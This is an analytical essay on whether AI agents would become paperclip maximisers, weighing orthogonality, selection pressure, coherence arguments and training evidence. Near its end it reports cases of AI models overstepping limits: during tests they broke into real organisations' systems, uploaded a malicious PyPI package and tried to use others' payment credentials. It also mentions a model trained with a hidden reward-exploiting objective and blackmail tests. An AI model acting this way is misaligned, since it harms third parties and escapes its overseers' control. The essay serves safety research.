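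Taylor also argues that goals fit some minds better than others. Paperclips seem most natural in the ontology of an agent with roughly human intelligence. A goal that reuses concepts the agent already needs for thinking takes less space to describe. Thinking harder also tends to make people's values more regular. For example, people who think a lot about personal identity are more likely to give up the idea that it depends on keeping the same atoms.

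These arguments give good reason to doubt that real minds divide neatly into beliefs and goals. They are weaker as objections to the comparison with a paid agent. Taylor largely accepts that comparison, though she would put the payment in the far future or in another universe, to make it more like a final goal. She points out that people working for such a payment would change their minds about what the aliens would reward and what counts as a paperclip. But then the paid agent's target drifts too, so drift alone doesn't put the agent that wants paperclips at a disadvantage.

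Her thesis also allows for superintelligences with very different goals. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that if they don't all end up with the same values, which values they have matters as much as ever.

*Orthogonality is Expensive* summarises a related argument by the writer Beren. A system that can accept any goal needs a general world model and has to search for a plan each time. A system trained for one goal can ignore whatever is irrelevant to it and learn good responses in advance, so it needs much less computation to run. This explains well why designers often choose specialised systems. But as a commenter replied, the orthogonality thesis requires only that each goal has some capable agent, not that one agent can switch between all goals. A system specialised in making paperclips would save computation just as any other specialised system would.

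*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* adds that an intelligence without values would face the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. But an agent rewarded for making paperclips would also face this problem.

### Would competition remove paperclip maximisers?

Even a small loss of efficiency could matter if agents competed for long enough. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), a writer using the name lumpenspace argued that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself, along with keeping their options open and improving their world models. The writer accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that superintelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that selection leads agents to want things like self-preservation and resources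 for their own sake, not just as means to other ends.

According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximiser has several burdens. It must keep its concept of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changes, and go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it acquired this goal by accident. It must also refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals that don't have these burdens.

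An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues more simply that an AI that doesn't waste effort on paperclips will get better at surviving than those that do, and will eventually displace them. However, a paperclip maximiser can put off making paperclips and put everything into growth and defence until it is safe from rivals. Lumpenspace grants that an agent can pursue science and computing power "for now" in this way, but doubts that its original motive would survive the process.

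The effect of such burdens depends on their size and on how long the competition lasts. Suppose a rival doubles its resources every round, while the maximiser multiplies its own by only 1.98. After 100 rounds, the maximiser has 37 per cent as much as the rival. But doubling can't go on for ever. An agent that started with a single atom would run out of atoms in the observable universe after about 266 rounds, when the maximiser would have about 7 per cent as much as its rival. If the maximiser multiplied its resources by 1.998 each round instead, it would have 77 per cent as much after 266 rounds. The essay doesn't estimate how large the burden is, so it doesn't establish which case is more realistic.

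One reply from critics in the online discussion was that the essay attacks a claim the strong thesis doesn't make. The thesis is about what someone who thoroughly understood intelligence could design, not which goals would survive a competition. This reply is correct about Arbital's version of the thesis, but the essay is still relevant to whether an agent with an arbitrary goal is likely to last.

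Another reply was that an agent could know that its goal was an accident of training and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they don't usually love them less for it. So lumpenspace would need to show that the agent has a motive to change its goal, and an agent that judges changes by its present goal usually has none.

Critics also doubted that selection reliably favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, and ants are very successful while doing very little of it. Simple machines that copied themselves quickly might outcompete cleverer ones, particularly once there were no new sources of energy to discover. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This answer shows that intelligence is useful in a conflict, but a paperclip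 maximiser can also be intelligent.

The history of life suggests that selection can turn means into ends, as lumpenspace claims. *Beliefs are Chosen to Serve Goals* points out that no animal's own goal is to spread its genes. Animals want things that have tended to help spread them. But this doesn't imply that selection will produce agents that value intelligence above all. Selection favored animals that reproduced, but they evolved many other desires instead of the goal of spreading their genes.

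### An agent that wins early

Selection removes inefficient agents only if they have competitors. A paperclip maximiser might gain a decisive lead before its inefficiency mattered, and then prevent any rival from appearing. In Christiano's model, an agent with a 5 per cent handicap has nearly an even chance of winning the first race, which is enough if there is only one race. Lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux of the dispute.

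According to the essay, a victorious agent can't stop thinking, because it still has to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict. In the discussion, lumpenspace added that dominant powers such as Rome and the British Empire didn't escape selection, and that a ruling agent that stagnated would break up into competing parts.

An agent that needs to keep thinking has a reason to value intelligence as a means, but a paperclip maximiser would do that anyway. The comparison with empires is more relevant, because an agent that spans many star systems might not be able to keep all its parts loyal. This resembles Christiano's worry about internal processes that spread themselves. But unlike an empire, whose people had their own interests, a maximiser could try to build parts that all shared its goal. Its success would depend on how reliably it could copy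 and check that goal, not on whether the goal was paperclips.

### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

Lumpenspace lists results that would count against the essay. For example, increasingly capable models might keep their literal training targets through major changes in ontology, self-modifying systems might protect whatever goals they inherit, or agents with narrow goals might regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

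Most of the evidence offered so far on both sides is about people. Lumpenspace notes that an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a desire to map radiation from the early universe. A critic replied that physics students don't usually change their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. Another commenter answered that losing faith in God can change a person's goals considerably. These examples suggest that some discoveries change some goals, but they may not apply to a superintelligent agent, because people have no separate utility function and can't inspect or rewrite their own brains.

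A more direct test would train two agents with the same design and computing power, one to make paperclips and the other to accumulate resources. Researchers could let both gather resources for a fixed time, compare the totals, and repeat the test with larger and larger agents. If the gap between the totals shrank towards zero as the agents grew, that would support the thesis even by Christiano's standard. If the gap widened, small agents would be a poor guide to how much efficiency a superintelligence would lose by wanting paperclips. The experiments on curiosity come closest to this test, but they compare ways of exploring rather than final goals, and they use small agents that can't redesign themselves.

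## Do incentives and current training methods lead to such an agent?

Comparing an agent that values paperclips with one that values resources requires a way to give each agent its goal. This is easy with a designed maximiser, because a person writes the utility function that the search uses. Developers training a neural network instead start with billions of random numbers and repeatedly adjust them to make the outputs they want more likely. They then test the network to find out what it does. If it has a goal, the goal is a by-product of whatever made its outputs score well. To change the goal, they have to train the network again and see what it does.

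### Reasons to build goal-directed agents

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has set out several reasons to expect people to build agents that pursue goals, along with his doubts about each. The simplest is that people have goals and want machines to help achieve them. If a machine were much more capable than its owner, the owner would do best to delegate nearly every decision to it. But Shah points out that only the person and the machine together need to be goal-directed. A factory manager could give the machine new instructions every morning, and it could plan brilliantly for one day without caring about the next. (Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe.)

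Pursuing a goal is also one of the few known ways for a machine to find solutions that people haven't thought of. Shah's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against a champion, which surprised expert players. He thinks this is a good argument for building agents that pursue goals, but would like researchers to look for alternatives, such as a system that reasons as people do but for much longer.

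Reinforcement learning trains agents with rewards, and its mathematics defines the best agent as the one with the highest total reward, so it seems to lead to maximisers. But Shah observed that the agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and trained on short episodes. Training an agent to be a chief executive by trial and error would take many complete careers. If each trial lasted five years and the agent needed 10,000 of them, it would have to run companies for 50,000 years in total.

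Shah wrote this before companies trained language models to carry out long tasks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed cybersecurity tests in September 2026 in which agents worked on a single task for 10 to 34 hours without human help. This is far short of five years, but an agent may not need to practise the whole job if it can apply what it learned on shorter tasks.

Two other arguments are weaker. One is that people and many animals are intelligent and goal-directed, but evolution produced them, and developers use other methods. Some also argue that a goal makes an agent predictable, just as we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves. Shah replies that predicting a catastrophe is a poor reason to build the agent that causes it.

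He concludes that people will build goal-directed agents by default unless someone finds another way to get the same abilities. But these agents need not be maximisers. A company might want a system that runs its factory profitably, obeys the law and changes course when told to. If the owner switched from paperclips to staples, a helpful assistant would switch too, whereas a paperclip maximiser would try to prevent the change.

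### Degrees of goal-directedness

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes between the objective a designer selects for and any goal the agent has. Insects live in complex societies because evolution gave them suitable instincts, but no insect is trying to maintain a society. Similarly, an agent could be very good at making paperclips without wanting any.

Ngo divides goal-directedness into six traits, and an agent can have each of them to different degrees. The table illustrates the traits with a paperclip example.

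| Trait | A full paperclip maximiser | A system with little of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Knows that its own computer is part of the world | A physics model that leaves itself out of its picture of the world |
| Planning | Compares a wide range of long plans | A question-answering system that only plans which sub-question to tackle next |
| Consequentialism | Ranks plans by the paperclips that result | An agent that refuses to lie whatever the result |
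| Scale | Cares about paperclips in distant galaxies and the far future | An agent that cares only about today's order |
| Coherence | Puts all its parts to work on one plan | A company whose departments obstruct one another |
| Flexibility | Makes a new plan when its supplier closes | An agent that repeats a routine after it has stopped working |

A calculator has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams.

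In Ngo's view, these traits don't come automatically with intelligence. A language model trained only to answer questions might learn to answer some that no person can, yet have almost none of these traits. Training is more likely to produce them if the environment is complex and full of competitors, because planning far ahead is useful there. Developers also have a commercial reason to favour them, because an agent that understands what its task is for can handle situations that nobody trained it on.

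Nobody can train an agent over centuries or across galaxies, so a goal of that scale would have to develop from a smaller one. Ngo thinks this could happen, because it happened to people. Our ancestors evolved in small groups, yet some people now try to influence the whole world for centuries to come. An agent trained to fill daily orders for paperclips might come to want as many paperclips as possible. But training would also have rewarded wanting to finish whatever order it was given, so the agent might equally learn that goal.

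### Could others exploit any agent that isn't a maximiser?

Some argue that these uncertainties don't matter, because any sufficiently capable agent will behave as though it maximised expected value, however people made it. Otherwise, they say, others could exploit it.

The agent with circular preferences prefers wire to machines, machines to cash, and cash to wire. Suppose it will pay a penny to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with wire and pays a penny to swap it for cash. It pays another to swap the cash for machines, and a third to swap the machines for wire. It now has the wire it started with and is three pence poorer. A trader who repeated this a million times would make £30,000. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

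The argument shows that an agent will be a maximiser only if there is a money pump for every violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, not just for the one in this example. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the argument's three premises: that violating any of the conditions makes an agent exploitable, that highly capable AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI behaves like a maximiser helps us predict it.

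Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, which is a problem for the claim about exploitability. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, whether one in ten or one in a trillion. This is odd, but the agent gets something for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the money pump for completeness in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Suppose an agent prefers 100 coils of wire to 99, but has no preference between a machine and either amount of wire. It might swap 100 coils for the machine, and then the machine for 99 coils, which would leave it worse off for certain. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already given up, which means refusing the second swap. No utility function fits its preferences, because the machine would have to be exactly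 as good as both 100 coils and 99. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works if the question is only how an agent will behave, rather than how it makes its decisions.

His objection to the claim that capable AI will avoid exploitation begins with company boards, which compete fiercely and often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank the options as follows:

- wire, machines, cash
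- machines, cash, wire
- cash, wire, machines

Each director has consistent preferences, but two out of three prefer wire to machines, two prefer machines to cash, and two prefer cash to wire. By majority vote, the board's preferences are therefore circular, but such boards survive. Exploiting them would take someone who knew their preferences and had the right things to trade. A swindler can more easily use lies, threats or better information, which would also work on a perfect maximiser.

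Removing every inconsistency also takes computing power and effort that developers could use to make the agent better at something else, such as understanding the stock market. Bales therefore expects competition only to push AI towards behaving like a maximiser, mostly in situations that the AI meets often or where somebody is likely to exploit it.

The premise about prediction fails because any behaviour fits some utility function, as Armstrong also noted. Even the agent that paid three pence could be a maximiser that values cash most at noon, machines most at one o'clock and wire most at two, in which case it got what it paid for each time. Some utility function also fits the behaviour of Shah's example, a robot that only twitches, but that robot won't gather resources or resist being turned off. Calling an agent a maximiser is informative only if we know something about its utility function,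 for instance that the function is simple or depends on the state of the world.

Defenders reply that the argument was always about agents that care about outcomes. Developers grade agents on their results, and an agent that trades in circles gets poor results, so training will tend to remove the habit. This prediction is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about how developers will train AI, which no theorem proves. The conclusion also holds only if the agent cares about outcomes and almost nothing else.

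One critic imagines a classroom stock market in which the pupils only want prices to show numbers they find funny, so they pass up many easy profits. A defender answers that these pupils would soon run out of money and that consistent traders would dominate. This is true of markets because losses remove traders, but a developer might keep a system that wasted a little money if it was honest and followed instructions.

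### Search and preferences in trained networks

Training can produce search that nobody programmed. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network that suggests moves with an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the explicit search. They trained a simple program to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity. In positions where the network had found a single best line of play, the predictions were right 92 per cent of the time. Interfering with the activity for the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

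Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found something similar in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in model or search and learned only from rewards, yet it formed internal plans that influenced its moves. The two results are evidence against the idea that trained networks only follow habits. But the aim of each game never changed, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep its aim in a different setting.

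Language models have no single game to win, so researchers have asked whether their preferences fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then calculated the utilities that best explained the choices. The fit was better for larger models. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in less than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. On more open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest calculated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

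This is evidence that general training makes models' preferences more consistent without anyone aiming for it. However, the models had to choose one option from each pair, so it is hard to distinguish indifference from having no preference. Stating consistent preferences is also different from searching for ways to satisfy them.

A maximiser would also have to judge each plan by the same standard every time. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an answer broke a rule, showing them the rule either alone or in a longer list. One answer encouraged a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke a rule about regulated advice when the model saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the whole list. Models were almost always more lenient with the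 list, and became less consistent as the list grew. Further training made them more consistent, but instructions to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. The experiment tested judgements about rules, not preferences, but an agent that scored its plans this way might change its ranking whenever someone added an unrelated rule.

Other tests measure whether a model uses the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2025) first measured how well models did the parts of a task and then gave them the whole task. A model that can measure blocks accurately and stack them well should be able to build a tall tower from the right blocks. If it builds a shorter one than its abilities allow, it isn't fully using them for the goal. Most models fell short in this way, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

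### Do errors become less systematic?

When a model fails, it might be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it might just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. "Incoherence" here means the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance.

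The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, among other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

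Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and possibly less, on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias (consistent error) fell faster with size than their variance (inconsistent error).

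Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can become more incoherent while becoming less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.12, and a large one has 0.01 and 0.04. Incoherence rises from 60 to 80 per cent, yet the large model's variance is only a third of the small one's, so it would be better at pursuing a goal.

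The tasks also had right answers, and the training objectives matched what people wanted fairly well. The paper warns that if developers specify an objective badly, consistent errors could make up most of the total error as models improve, because the other errors shrink. Averaging several answers also reduces variance in proportion to their number. An agent usually can't undo an action and try again, but it can compare several plans before it acts.

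### What training with rewards selects for

Suppose developers train an agent to run paperclip factories and reward it according to a counter on the production line. Even if the agent becomes very good at the job, we still don't know what it wants, or whether it wants anything.

Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to pursue the reward signal. Turner expects training to strengthen whatever thoughts and actions came before the reward, which need not include any thought of the reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a more general account. They treat the agent as a collection of patterns of thought that compete for influence over its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Several kinds of motive would do well by this standard:

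- The agent might want reward, or want training to favour it.
- It might have some unrelated long-term goal, and behave well so that developers keep it in use.
- It might have a jumble of drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

If the counter is always accurate, all three lead to the same paperclips and the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. Which one the agent ends up with depends on other things, such as which is simplest for a network to learn. They would lead to different behavior in a factory where the agent could edit the counter. An agent that wanted reward would edit it, while one whose drives included making real paperclips might not.

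Mistakes in the rewards can favour one motive over another, just as the jeweller's mistaken labels favoured the wrong concept of diamond. Whenever the counter is wrong, the agent can get more reward by following the count than by making paperclips, and training then strengthens reward-seeking.

Anthropic's persona selection model is another proposed account of why AI assistants tend to behave like people. On this account, a language model first learns from human writing to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. The agent in the factory would then do whatever it expected that character to do. People rarely write about characters who care only about paperclips, so such training would make developers less likely to create a paperclip maximiser by accident, though it wouldn't stop them from trying to create one.

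Developers have had some success in training models to pursue a chosen objective. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective so that four teams could practise detecting it. The objective was to exploit the supposed flaws of the reward models used in its training. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours that were rewarded.

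Getting an objective to carry over to new situations is often harder. In 2026 Anthropic found that training a model on examples very similar to a blackmail test made it blackmail much less in that test, but didn't improve its results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour even though this material was nothing like the tests. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

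Someone who wanted a paperclip maximiser would face the same difficulty. Rewarding a model for paperclips in factories might produce an agent that maximises them in factories and behaves like an ordinary assistant elsewhere. Tests might not reveal this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't put a model in every possible situation, so they have to infer its behaviour from a limited set of tests. OpenAI also found that models which frequently reasoned about the tests themselves respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

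### Giving a language model a goal in words

A developer can skip training a new goal into a language model and put the goal in the prompt instead. For example, the developer can prompt the model to make as many paperclips as possible and connect it to software that lets it send emails, place orders and control machines. The model writes a plan and takes a step, the software returns the result, and the model generates the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or someone stops it.

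Each part of a maximiser has a rough counterpart in the loop. The instruction replaces the utility function, what the model has learned about the world replaces the explicit world model, and its written reasoning replaces the search. Nobody has to define a paperclip, because the model can already distinguish one from a wire hook that can't hold paper.

But the model usually considers a few plans and picks one that seems good, without calculating expected values. Other things it learned in training can also conflict with the instruction, so it might refuse to steal wire, ask the owner whether to continue, or decide that a full warehouse is enough.

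A developer could bring the system closer to the formula by having one copy of the model propose 100 plans and another estimate, with probabilities, how many paperclips each would produce. An ordinary program could then carry out the plan with the highest expected number. This would be a maximiser in the formula's sense, and people could build a crude version with existing models. It would be only as capable as its proposals and forecasts, and it would favour plans that the forecaster overrated. If either copy held back because it disapproved of a plan, the system would no longer be maximising paperclips alone.

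### Test tasks pursued into real systems

Events in 2026 showed how far an agent given a goal in words may go. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident. Nine days before the July disclosure, OpenAI had reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

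In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, from a target computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released models have.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

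The model pursued money and a phone number without being told to. These were instrumental goals, pursued because they might help it reach the flag, much as a paperclip maximiser pursues wire. An agent can therefore reason this way without a utility function or a programmed search.

In other respects the models behaved unlike maximisers. An agent that cared only about the flag would have stopped only if stopping helped it get the flag. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real internet, although it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems, but only after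 trying and failing to abandon its task.

Mythos 5's beliefs also seem to have shifted to suit its task. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unmistakable. A maximiser would have no reason to deceive itself, because it could accept that the victims were real and attack them anyway, and its forecasts would be worse if it distorted them to suit its goal. This behaviour fits Taylor's doubt that real minds divide neatly into beliefs and goals better than it fits the formula.

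In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it attributed them partly to misalignment, namely biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to cause harm to complete a task. In a simulated version of the test where the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. In those cases the newer models always wrote first, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system.

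Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But retrieving a flag is a goal with a definite end, so we can't tell from these incidents what the same models would do if told to make as many paperclips as possible.
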